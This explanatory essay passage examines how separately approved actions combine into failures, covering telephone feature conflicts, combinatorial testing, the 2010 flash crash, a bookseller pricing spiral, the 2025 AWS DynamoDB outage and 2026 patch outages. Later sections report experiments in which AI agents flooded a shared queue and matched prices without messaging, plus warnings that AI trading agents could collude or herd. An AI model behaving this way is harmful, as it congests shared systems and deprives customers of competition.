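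Complete information about the features doesn't always settle what should happen. Suppose Dana forwards her calls to Eli, and Eli forwards his to Frank. Zave shows that whether a call for Dana should ring at Frank's desk depends on why they set up the forwarding. If Dana is on holiday and Eli is her secretary, the call should follow Eli to Frank's desk. But if Eli is on holiday, Frank is his secretary, and Dana has borrowed Eli's office, the call should stop at that office, where Dana can answer it. The configuration is the same in both cases, so checking it alone can't determine which outcome is right.

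Some researchers waited until a call was in progress to resolve conflicts. They used a *feature manager*, a program in the network that monitors calls and intervenes when features conflict. Early designs used tables of compatible feature pairs, which somebody had to extend for every new feature. Marples and Magill built a manager that needed no tables. It treated it as a conflict whenever more than one feature tried to handle the same event, found the possible resolutions by trying and undoing them, and chose one by precedence. This suits call waiting and forwarding, but it would probably miss the conflict in Dana's case, because screening and forwarding respond to different events.

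Other designs had features negotiate through software agents, which exchanged proposals until all of them accepted an outcome. Calder and colleagues could find only two industrial implementations of any run-time method. They attribute the weak results partly to a lack of information about the features, which makes it hard for a manager to choose well between them. Many designs just ended the call. Calder and colleagues defend this as reasonable, since losing a call does little harm and a better resolution might still confuse the user. The defence is much weaker for an agent's action that is harmful to abandon halfway, such as a database migration.

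Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave tried to make feature conflicts easier to manage by restructuring the whole system. In their architecture, each feature is a separate module in a chain. Signals for a call travel along the chain, and each module can pass them on, change them or stop them, so the order of the modules determines which feature acts first. According to the project's history, *Distributed Feature Composition*, they had the idea in December 1996. Their team at AT&T later used the architecture to deliver eleven advanced features in two months for the first customer trial of CallVantage, an internet telephone service that later served 100,000 customers. Its principles also became part of an industry standard for internet telephone software.

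This is the best evidence that the architecture works in practice, and it postdates the pessimistic review. However, the history doesn't report how many interactions the team avoided or missed, and one team built all eleven features. The chain also doesn't determine what the features should do together. *About Feature Interaction*, a guide to Zave's research, describes a later paper that adds common conventions for features that change addresses, like those that caused Dana's problem.

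Conventions are harder to enforce when the features come from competing companies. Calder and colleagues expected this to become normal as telephone networks opened to outside providers. Companies would keep service details private, so many features would first run together on a live network, and it wasn't clear who would be responsible for a conflict. Agreeing on data formats wouldn't solve this, because a format specifies how to call a service but not how the service affects others. Similarly, a description of an AI agent's tool that lists only its inputs and outputs omits how the tool affects other tools.

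The review predicted similar conflicts in homes, where services from independent companies may control the same appliance, or one appliance may affect another. For example, a rule that opens a window when the air is stale could cool the room enough to trigger a rule that turns on the heating. Features can also conflict in a parked car when a thief hits the front of it, because the safety system treats the impact as a crash and unlocks every door so that the passengers can escape.

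### The number of combinations

A telephone company with 50 features has 1,225 pairs to consider, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four. Adding one more feature creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new sets of three. These figures are too low, because a feature can also conflict with another copy of itself, as when two people forward their calls to each other and a call loops between them. The result can also depend on whether two features belong to one person or to two.

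Researchers often dealt with this by *filtering*. A quick first pass discards combinations that seem unlikely to interact, and a slower analysis covers only the rest. Calder and colleagues found that many researchers had come to accept automated tools only as a guide to where people should look. Filtering saves a lot of work, but the first pass can miss the most troublesome interactions, which are often between features that seemed unrelated.

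Testers can also cover many combinations in one test. With 25 of the 50 features active, a single test includes 300 pairs and 2,300 sets of three. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 settings that can each take ten values. Testing every configuration would take 10²⁰ tests. There are 48,450,000 ways to choose values for four of the settings, but each test covers 4,845 of them, so about 20,000 well-chosen tests may be enough to cover them all.

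### How many conditions a failure needs

Covering every set of four is worthwhile only if few failures need five or more conditions at once. To check this, Kuhn and colleagues used records of real failures and counted the conditions needed to trigger each one. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

Records of medical device recalls in the United States over 15 years included 342 recalls of devices controlled by software, of which 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the fault. Only three of these faults needed more than two conditions, and none needed more than four, so testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of them. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more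 than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and concluded that no failure they reviewed needed more than four to six conditions.

Testing pairs sometimes misses many bugs. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, it found over 80% of two classes of bug but only about half of the bugs in two other components. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that it found 50 to 97% of faults across earlier studies.

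These records contain only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. A failure that needs eight conditions might never have been reproduced, or might be among the 233 recalls with too little detail. However, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute last updated in 2024, cites several studies in which tests of every combination of four to six values found all the faults that exhaustive testing found, though it says this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

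The pattern probably applies best to AI agents' changes when they resemble the settings in these studies, such as switches in a configuration file that each have a few possible values. For those changes, testing combinations of up to six is a reasonable use of limited time. But a "condition" in these studies is an input or setting of a program, not a separately approved change. One change may supply two conditions, or it may supply one that matters only after five others.

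Shared spending limits and Heng's rings of requirements don't follow the pattern, because violating them can take any number of changes. In code, three changes can fail together even when every pair passes. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well when a failure depends on a sequence of events, which is common when agents respond to each other's changes.

Testing combinations also requires someone to specify the right result. If a test turned on screening and forwarding together, Dana's call would reach Frank without an error, and the test would pass unless it checked the person she reached against her screening list.

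## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Most telephone conflicts end within a single call, but trading programs can affect each other for much longer because each one responds to prices and volumes that the others keep changing. On 6 May 2010 such programs contributed to the *flash crash*, in which US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by more points within a day than ever before. The programs' interaction is an example of the third route to joint failure described earlier, in which approved standing instructions react to each other.

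The crash began in the *E-mini*, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. One contract was worth a little over $50,000 at the time. Traders used it to bet on the whole share market or to protect themselves against a fall.

### A sell order tied to trading volume

In September 2010, staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash. Part of its analysis came from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), which used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade.

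According to the joint report, prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce when a mutual fund company, wanting to protect shares it owned, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

| Eastern time | What happened in the E-mini |
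|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts and the price falls 5.1% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon begins to rise |
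| 3:08 | The price is almost back to where it started |

The fast traders were 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts active that day. They bought and sold constantly but kept their combined position small, rarely above 4,000 contracts. They were among the first to buy what the fund sold, and then they had to resell it. With few other buyers, they often sold to each other, so the same contracts changed hands repeatedly.

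This resale raised trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster as volume rose. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Selling a fixed share of the volume is normally cautious, because heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy. Here, much of the trading came from firms passing contracts among themselves, so high volume was a poor sign that the market could absorb more selling.

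Other traders spread the fall to the share market by buying E-minis, which had become cheap, and selling the matching shares or funds. Some of those shares kept falling after the E-mini had recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than at 2:40. The sellers included many small investors with *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. A stop-loss order protects one investor, but the sale it triggers can lower the price enough to trigger the next order.

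### Every order was permitted

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, responded to the joint report the day after it came out. It said the fund's orders were legitimate and that the fund entered them in a way that was normal market practice. The fund had $75 billion of investments and was protecting about 5% of them. Its program sent many small orders, and other traders didn't know the total. The exchange's automatic checks on credit, order size and price all worked as designed.

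The fast traders weren't breaking any rule either. Nobody had to keep buying E-minis in a falling market, and the fast traders routinely resold contracts within seconds. Even a careful approval check of any single order that afternoon would have given no reason to reject it.

The invariant is harder to state for a market than for a budget, because bad news should lower prices, so a rule can't simply forbid them to fall. A reasonable version is that prices should not move far merely because orders arrive faster than buyers can respond. None of the checks on single orders tested for that, and it's hard to see how one could, since it depends on what other traders are doing.

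### A loop between two booksellers

The trading loop involved thousands of accounts, but a loop between two booksellers on Amazon is simple enough to calculate exactly. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen describes how a member of his laboratory tried to buy an out-of-print book on fly development in 2011. Used copies started at $35.54. The two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each, and close to $2.8 million each the next day.

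Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook, slightly undercutting it. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin.

If bordeebook's price is *p* at the start of a round, profnath changes its price to 0.9983*p*, and bordeebook then changes its own to

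1.270589 × 0.9983 × *p* ≈ 1.2684*p*.

Each round therefore raises the price by about 26.8%. A book that starts at $100 costs $1,078 after ten rounds, $11,623 after twenty and about $23.4 million after 52, which takes a little over seven weeks at one round a day. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed it, and bordeebook's rule lowered its price to $134.97.

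Neither rule causes trouble by itself. If bordeebook keeps its price at $100, profnath charges $99.83 and stays there. If profnath keeps its price at $100, bordeebook charges $127.06 and stays there. When both rules run together, prices spiral upwards if the product of the two factors is above 1 and drift down if it is below 1, as they would have done if bordeebook had multiplied by 1.001.

Anyone who knew both factors could have found the problem by multiplying them. Neither seller knew the other's factor in advance, but either could have set a maximum price. Eisen points out that neither program checked whether its prices were sensible. A $200 limit on either seller's price would have ended the spiral whatever rule the other seller used, so an approver can sometimes prevent a runaway loop without understanding every rule in it.

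### When resale makes a volume rule run away

A similar calculation shows how resale could affect the fund's program. Suppose that other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program sells *S*ₜ contracts in minute *t*, the total volume is 20,000 + *mS*ₜ. In the next minute it sells 9% of that:

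*S*ₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × (20,000 + *mS*ₜ).

If 0.09*m* is below 1, the program's sales settle at 1,800 / (1 − 0.09*m*) contracts a minute. That is about 1,980 without resale (*m* = 1), about 3,270 if each contract changes hands five times, and 18,000 if each changes hands ten times. If *m* exceeds about 11, sales keep growing until the order is complete.

The figure of 20,000 and the values of *m* are made up, and in a real market both change from second to second. But the example shows that the same 9% rule can produce steady or explosive selling, depending on how other people trade. The real program's selling was far from explosive, averaging about 2,700 contracts a minute during the fall. If resale sped it up, it probably made a large order execute somewhat faster when there were hardly any buyers.

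### The dispute about what caused the crash

CME Group thought the joint report gave the fund's order too much weight. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. In the three and a half minutes when the price fell fastest, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales. It also sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising, which agrees with the joint report's figure of 35,000 sold during the fall.

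The same program, following the same rule, sold about 40,000 contracts into a recovering market. This is good evidence that the order alone wasn't enough to cause a crash and that the result depended on the state of the market.

The percentages are less convincing because total sales include the contracts that fast traders resold to each other, which makes the fund's share look small. It is better to compare the fund's sales with the number of contracts these traders were prepared to hold. In the 2017 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. The fund sold almost six times as many while prices were falling.

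The 5% figure could also result from the rule itself. The program sold 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share of the current minute would be only 4.5%. Still, the fund was one large seller among many, and others made over 95% of the sales in the worst minutes. Investors who were reducing their holdings that day, more than 1,200 accounts, sold between 10,000 and 20,000 contracts a minute around the lowest point.

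Researchers disagreed about what kind of orders the fund had sent. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately at the best available price, which would mean it waited for buyers to come to it. A later study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

In the 2014 revision of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse. When a price was about to move, these traders tended to take the last few contracts available at the old price before anyone slower could. In a calm market this only speeds up small price changes, but when almost everyone is selling, it uses up the remaining buy orders and pushes the price down further. In a survey of US investment advisers a few weeks after the crash, over 80% thought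 that overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading was a main cause.

The 2017 version concentrates on a narrower finding that is more useful for approval. The fast traders' buying and selling had the same relationship to price changes during the fall as on the previous three days. They didn't panic or switch strategies. A regulator who had tested their programs on 3, 4 and 5 May would have seen the same behaviour that contributed to the crash on the 6th, but on those days it did no harm.

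CME Group had an interest in the outcome because the crash began in its market. Kirilenko and colleagues had the best data, but the account records are confidential, and they acknowledged that other researchers would probably never be able to check their results.

In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Sarao with 22 criminal counts. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included *spoofing*, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. Just before the crash, Sarao had placed orders for thousands of E-mini contracts. Fake sell orders make it look as though many people want to sell, which can lead other traders and their programs to expect prices to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

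Sarao's orders were not legitimate, so to the extent that they mattered, the crash wasn't purely a case of permitted actions combining badly. His guilty plea doesn't establish how much they mattered. Fake orders could have made real buyers scarcer, but the fund's program and the fast traders' resale would still have interacted as they did. A check on single orders would also have had difficulty detecting spoofing, because a fake order looks like a real one until the trader cancels it. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had concluded in 2010 that ["there was no one culprit"], and the case against Sarao added another contributor without changing that conclusion.

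### Why a five-second pause worked

A CME Group mechanism called *stop logic* caused the pause at 2:45:28. It takes effect when stop orders would trigger one another and move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then sets a new starting price by auction, as it does each morning.

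The five-second pause was long enough for trading programs to respond, and it interrupted the loop in two ways. Fast traders couldn't resell to each other, so volume stopped growing. Buyers could also place orders without the price moving before they finished. CME Group credits the orders that arrived during the pause with starting the recovery.

Stop logic paused trading without anyone having to work out which programs were interacting, but the price had already fallen 5.1% by then. It triggers only when a single chain of stop orders would move the price too far, so a longer fall in smaller steps doesn't trigger it. It also covered only the E-mini. Individual shares had no comparable protection, and some traded at a penny because dealers had left token offers to buy at prices they never expected to pay. CME Group asked regulators to ban such offers and to adopt similar pauses in every market.

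### Checks on one firm and limits on the whole market

Regulators strengthened both kinds of protection after the crash. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which the agency proposed in January 2010 and adopted that November, covers brokers that send orders to stock exchanges. The broker's software must block an order before it goes out if it would take the customer over a preset credit limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The software has to count a customer's orders together, so it can stop someone from exceeding the limit through many small orders.

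This check is useful, but it covers only one firm at a time. Ten brokers could each let a customer sell 1,000 contracts, well within that customer's means, in a market with buyers for only 6,000. Each broker would know only about its own customer's order. Dividing the amount the market could absorb among the brokers in advance would help, if someone could determine that amount. The rule doesn't cover futures like the E-mini, so it wouldn't have applied to the fund's order. Even if it had, the trade would probably have passed, because the fund could easily afford it and the individual orders were small.

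Price bands and trading halts apply to the whole market. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC reported that stock exchanges had proposed five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices swung sharply. A system called *limit up-limit down* later replaced these pauses. It stops shares from trading outside a band around their average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

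The price reflects everybody's orders, including those from programs the regulator doesn't know about. A limit on the price therefore works even for loops that nobody predicted, much as a maximum price would have worked for the booksellers. But real bad news can also trigger the limit, so it sometimes delays a price change that ought to happen.

Trading halts can cause problems of their own when a system has many. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, diverged from the value of their holdings. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day. When some of the shares in a basket aren't trading, it's hard to know what the fund is worth, so traders who would normally buy an underpriced fund may stay away. Each halt followed its rule, but together the halts may have removed buyers the market needed.

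Kirilenko and colleagues still favoured short pauses over taxes or fees on fast trading, provided the market reopened in a coordinated way. Pausing agents could be riskier, because a half-finished database migration may not be able to wait a few seconds as safely as an order to sell.

### Agents built on the same model

The programs in the flash crash came from different firms and followed different rules. AI agents could produce stronger feedback loops because many run on the same few models and tend to make the same choices.

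Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Each request was ordinary, and an agent that asked less often would probably have lost its place to the others. The agents' repeated requests also made the congestion worse, which gave them more reason to keep asking. The problem was the number of requests, so limiting how often each agent may ask would help, but approving requests one by one would not. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on good practice, but it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the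 model cooperates.

The same work gives several examples of how alike these agents can be. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their copy of the code. In a writing workshop, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

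Suppose that 100 trading agents each have a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about ten will sell on a typical day, and more than 20 will sell on fewer than one day in a thousand. If they all make the same decision, nobody sells on nine days out of ten, and all 100 sell at once on the tenth. An approver who tested one agent alone would measure a 10% chance of selling in both cases and couldn't tell which case applied.

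Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different information and run on models from different companies, but it still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. Similar behavior doesn't always lead to a crash. In a pricing game, after Anthropic had removed every way of sending messages, agents selling the same product still matched each other's prices to the penny using only a public price list. Those prices were stable, but customers lost the benefit of competition.

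The Bank of England raised a similar concern in an April 2025 paper. It warned that firms using similar models and data might take similar positions and so amplify a shock, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. It also said that better risk management and more personalised strategies could make firms less likely to follow each other. That October, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

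Hall sounded more worried a year later. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that such agents could collude, increase volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers. None of these warnings concerns a crash that AI agents have already caused. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes Wharton School research suggesting that AI traders with good information could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices are rising, and so profit from the feedback loop those investors create.

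The fall in the E-mini lasted only 13 minutes, and human approval is unlikely to be the main safeguard at that speed. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in June 2026 that relying on a person to check everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

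The Bank is instead trying to study agents in combination. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes the Bank's plans for simulations and scenario analysis, which focus on herding that could make a selloff worse. Unlike a broker's check, a simulation can expose a loop between programs before they trade with real money, but only if it includes the right programs. A simulation with ten agents of different designs could easily miss a selloff caused by most firms choosing the same model.

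## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 and the patch failures of November 2026

A single company's programs can also combine badly, as the trading programs of many firms did in the flash crash. On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of one program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, left DynamoDB, a major database, without an internet address in the company's Northern Virginia region. People couldn't make new connections to the database there for almost three hours, and services that depended on it had problems until the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the cause in detail.

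### How the system updated DynamoDB's addresses

A program that uses DynamoDB first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns numerical addresses. These addresses belong to load balancers, which spread requests across many servers. The set of load balancers changes as demand shifts and hardware fails, so software must frequently update DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records.

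AWS divided the work between two components. The *Planner* monitored the load balancers and periodically wrote a new plan for each *endpoint*, a name that programs use to reach the service. Each plan listed the load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. The *Enactor* put plans into effect by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors ran independently in separate zones of the region, so the others could continue if one failed.

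Before an Enactor started on a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated the endpoints one at a time, each in a Route 53 transaction, which prevented two Enactors from leaving a mixture of two plans. If another Enactor was updating the same endpoint, it retried until it succeeded. After the last endpoint, it deleted any plans much older than the one it had just applied.

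### How the addresses disappeared

The table shows the sequence with invented plan numbers.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 and starts | | 9 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying at other endpoints | Checks plan 50 and starts | 9 |
| 3 | Still retrying | Applies plan 50 to every endpoint | 50 |
| 4 | Reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 10 | Starts its clean-up | 10 |
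| 5 | | Deletes plan 10 because it is far older than plan 50 | None |

The slow Enactor's check was correct at step 1 and out of date by step 4. Deleting plan 10 removed every address from the main endpoint.

Steps 4 and 5 fit the definition of jointly unsafe changes if the invariant is that the endpoint always has at least one address. The overwrite alone would have left DynamoDB with an outdated list of load balancers, many of which probably still worked, and the clean-up alone would have deleted a plan that was no longer in use. The clean-up assumed that a very old plan couldn't be in use, and the overwrite made that assumption false.

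Unlike the two doctors, the Enactors wrote to the same record, but the first-committer-wins rule still might not have caught the conflict. That rule only detects conflicting writes by transactions that overlap, and the slow Enactor's successful attempt could have been a new transaction that began after the fast one had finished with that endpoint. When PostgreSQL makes Bob's request run again, the retry is safe because the program counts the doctors again, whereas the Enactor retried its write without repeating its check.

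According to AWS, deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying later plans, so people had to fix it by hand. Having three Enactors protected the service if one broke down, but all three depended on the same records.

### The services that failed in turn

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | New connections to DynamoDB start to fail |
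| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers identify the DNS records as the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the records, and connections return over the next 15 minutes |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages EC2's servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | That system has recovered, but a backlog of network settings starts to build up |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off automatic failover for load balancers |
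| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 is back to normal |
| 2:20 p.m. | Container services recover |

Amazon's running updates give slightly different times, with the cause found by 12:26 a.m. and all services normal by 3:01 p.m. But engineers were still restoring some clusters of Redshift, a data analysis service, early on 21 October.

Most of the delay came after DynamoDB had recovered. EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, uses management software that holds a *lease* on each physical server, a claim that expires unless the software renews it. Renewing a lease required DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. Virtual computers already running kept working, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, and the system made no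 progress until engineers reduced the load.

EC2 could then start new computers, but their network settings arrived late. Some computers failed the load balancers' health checks because their settings had not arrived, so the load balancers removed them, then put them back when they passed a later check. The switching overloaded the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of service. Removing a computer that fails its check and moving traffic away from a troubled zone are both usually sensible, but here the two rules made a shortage worse, much as resale and the volume rule did in the flash crash.

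These failures caused others. Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, lost some of its internal capacity. Callers to businesses that used Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, heard busy tones or silence. For a while, Redshift customers in every region couldn't run queries with one kind of login, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

Engineers ended the load balancer problem by switching off an automatic safeguard. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein, who writes about software failures, predicts a harder version of this problem, in which AI agents try to repair a failure they can't handle and make it worse. People may end up fighting agents that keep repeating the failed repair. This is a forecast, but EC2's lease managers show how repeated recovery attempts can prevent recovery.

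### Three ways to close the gap between check and use

The slow Enactor acted on a stale read, which programmers call a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. The procurement agent with the $20,000 limit made the same error. Three common repairs protect against it to different degrees.

The simplest fix is to check again just before writing. With that check, the slow Enactor would have compared plan 10 with plan 50 and stopped. However, if the check and the write are separate operations, another Enactor can still write between them. Cutting the gap from ten minutes to ten milliseconds makes this much less likely, but a program can stall between the two operations, and rare errors have many chances to occur in a large system. If one write in a million went wrong, a system that made 100,000 writes a day would have an error every ten days on average.

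Version numbers close the gap if the store enforces them. The store accepts a plan only if its number is higher than the current plan's, and it compares and writes in one indivisible step. It would reject plan 10 no matter how long ago the Enactor had checked it, and no process would have to wait. This is a form of the optimistic concurrency control described earlier. It would also make the clean-up safe, because once every endpoint had reached plan 50, none could go back to plan 10. An operator who wanted the old addresses back would have to issue them under a new number. But a version number on one record doesn't protect a rule that covers several, so both doctors could still go off call if each doctor's row had its own number.

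A *lock* can protect such rules. One Enactor would hold it while checking, applying and cleaning up, and the other two would wait. This is safe as long as every program that changes the records uses the lock. But one slow Enactor would delay all newer plans, which defeats much of the purpose of having three. If the Enactor crashed while holding the lock, the others could wait forever, so designers often make locks expire, as EC2's leases do.

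If the lock can expire, the original fault can recur. An Enactor could confirm that it holds the lock and then stall until the lock expires. Another Enactor could then take over and write plan 50, after which the first could resume and write plan 10. To prevent this, the store can number each holder of the lock and refuse writes from earlier holders, which is the same method as the version-number repair.

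Version numbers look like the best choice for DynamoDB's plans, because plans have a natural order and each one replaces an endpoint's entire record. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them on again, but it didn't specify the repair. One possible protection is to refuse any change that would leave an endpoint without addresses. Like a maximum price for the two booksellers, this would work even if nobody had predicted the sequence of events.

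Some of the other promised changes limit damage in this way. One caps how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Another slows incoming work to EC2's network systems when the queue gets long. AWS also planned to test how EC2's lease managers recover, since engineers had no established procedure for that during the outage.

### What officials and companies said about the November 2026 outages

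A software patch can have the same gap between check and use. If a team tests a patch on Monday and installs it on Thursday, after ten other patches, the team hasn't tested it on the system as it is on Thursday. This gap is relevant to the US outages of November 2026 because officials connected several of them with hurried patching. However, most of the public statements are brief and give different causes.

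| Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by maintenance, a shift of traffic and peak demand |
| Federal Aviation Administration | New cabling work that flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system |
| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" |
| Apple | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, which the director of national intelligence connected with patches |

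ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the explanations for the aviation agency, Chase and Apple, none of which mentions a security patch. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said their causes differed.

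The NSA disruption has the clearest link to patching, although the NSA's statement of 17 November mentions only "scheduled routine maintenance". The agency's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Clayton as saying in a television interview that patching related to PHP, a common programming language, had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected". Several unnamed sources also blamed PHP patches, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

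The link to patching is weaker for the banks. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patching to the bank outages as well as the NSA's. Chase's "software bug" could equally be a flaw in a patch or something else.

### Whether patches broke each other

An investigator would show that two patches were jointly unsafe by installing each one alone on a copy of the system, confirming that it worked, and then installing both and reproducing the failure. No public statement about these outages reports such a test. If one patch alone stops an old server from restarting, that patch is unsafe for that server, and a good test of it could have caught the problem. Clayton's description would fit either a single unsafe patch or two patches that fail only in combination.

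DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, connected the NSA outage with a possible "series of software upgrades". Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, cites an unnamed congressional official who told the *Washington Sun* that organisations were installing "a lot of patches all at once", in numbers their systems weren't built to handle. But a large number of patches can cause an outage even if no two of them conflict, because staff may have less time to test each one or the installations themselves may overload the system.

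Microsoft's outage is the best documented case of several causes acting together. It began on 12 November and lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect behind it had been in place since a July update. In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) explains that three conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams service had moved to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Under that load, the defect made servers stop responding.

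The July update had therefore run for months without causing this failure, and the maintenance and the traffic shift were ordinary operations. Microsoft maintains that even the combination would have been harmless without the defect, which makes this failure different from the two requests for 60, where neither request was faulty. It is closer to the faults Kuhn and colleagues counted, which appear only when several conditions hold at once. Testing the July update under heavy load might have found the defect.

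The evidence so far supports the simpler explanation, that individual changes were faulty or didn't suit the systems that received them. It doesn't rule out conflicts between patches, since neither the NSA nor the banks have published anything as detailed as Amazon's account. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

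Conflicts between patches should become more likely as patching speeds up. Suppose that 1% of patches are faulty by themselves and that one pair in 10,000 conflicts. A batch of ten patches then has an expected 0.1 faulty patches and 0.0045 conflicts. In a batch of 200, both numbers are about two, because the number of pairs has grown from 45 to 19,900. These rates are invented, but whatever the rates are, conflicts increase faster than single faults as batches get larger.

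AI is one reason for larger batches, since it finds security flaws faster than organisations can test the fixes. Forlini cites a report that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that a person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. He offered no evidence that this caused a particular outage. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said staff can't always test every update fully, but he considered the disruption a necessary phase because attackers can exploit known flaws while an organisation waits to patch them.

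Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wants companies to warn customers before large upgrades, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*. Mullin said the government wouldn't pressure them to. Advance notice would let a bank avoid installing two suppliers' upgrades on the same night, which would make it easier to tell which one caused a failure. If the upgrades conflict, though, the failure will still occur once both are installed.

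## Coding agents whose patches pass alone and fail together

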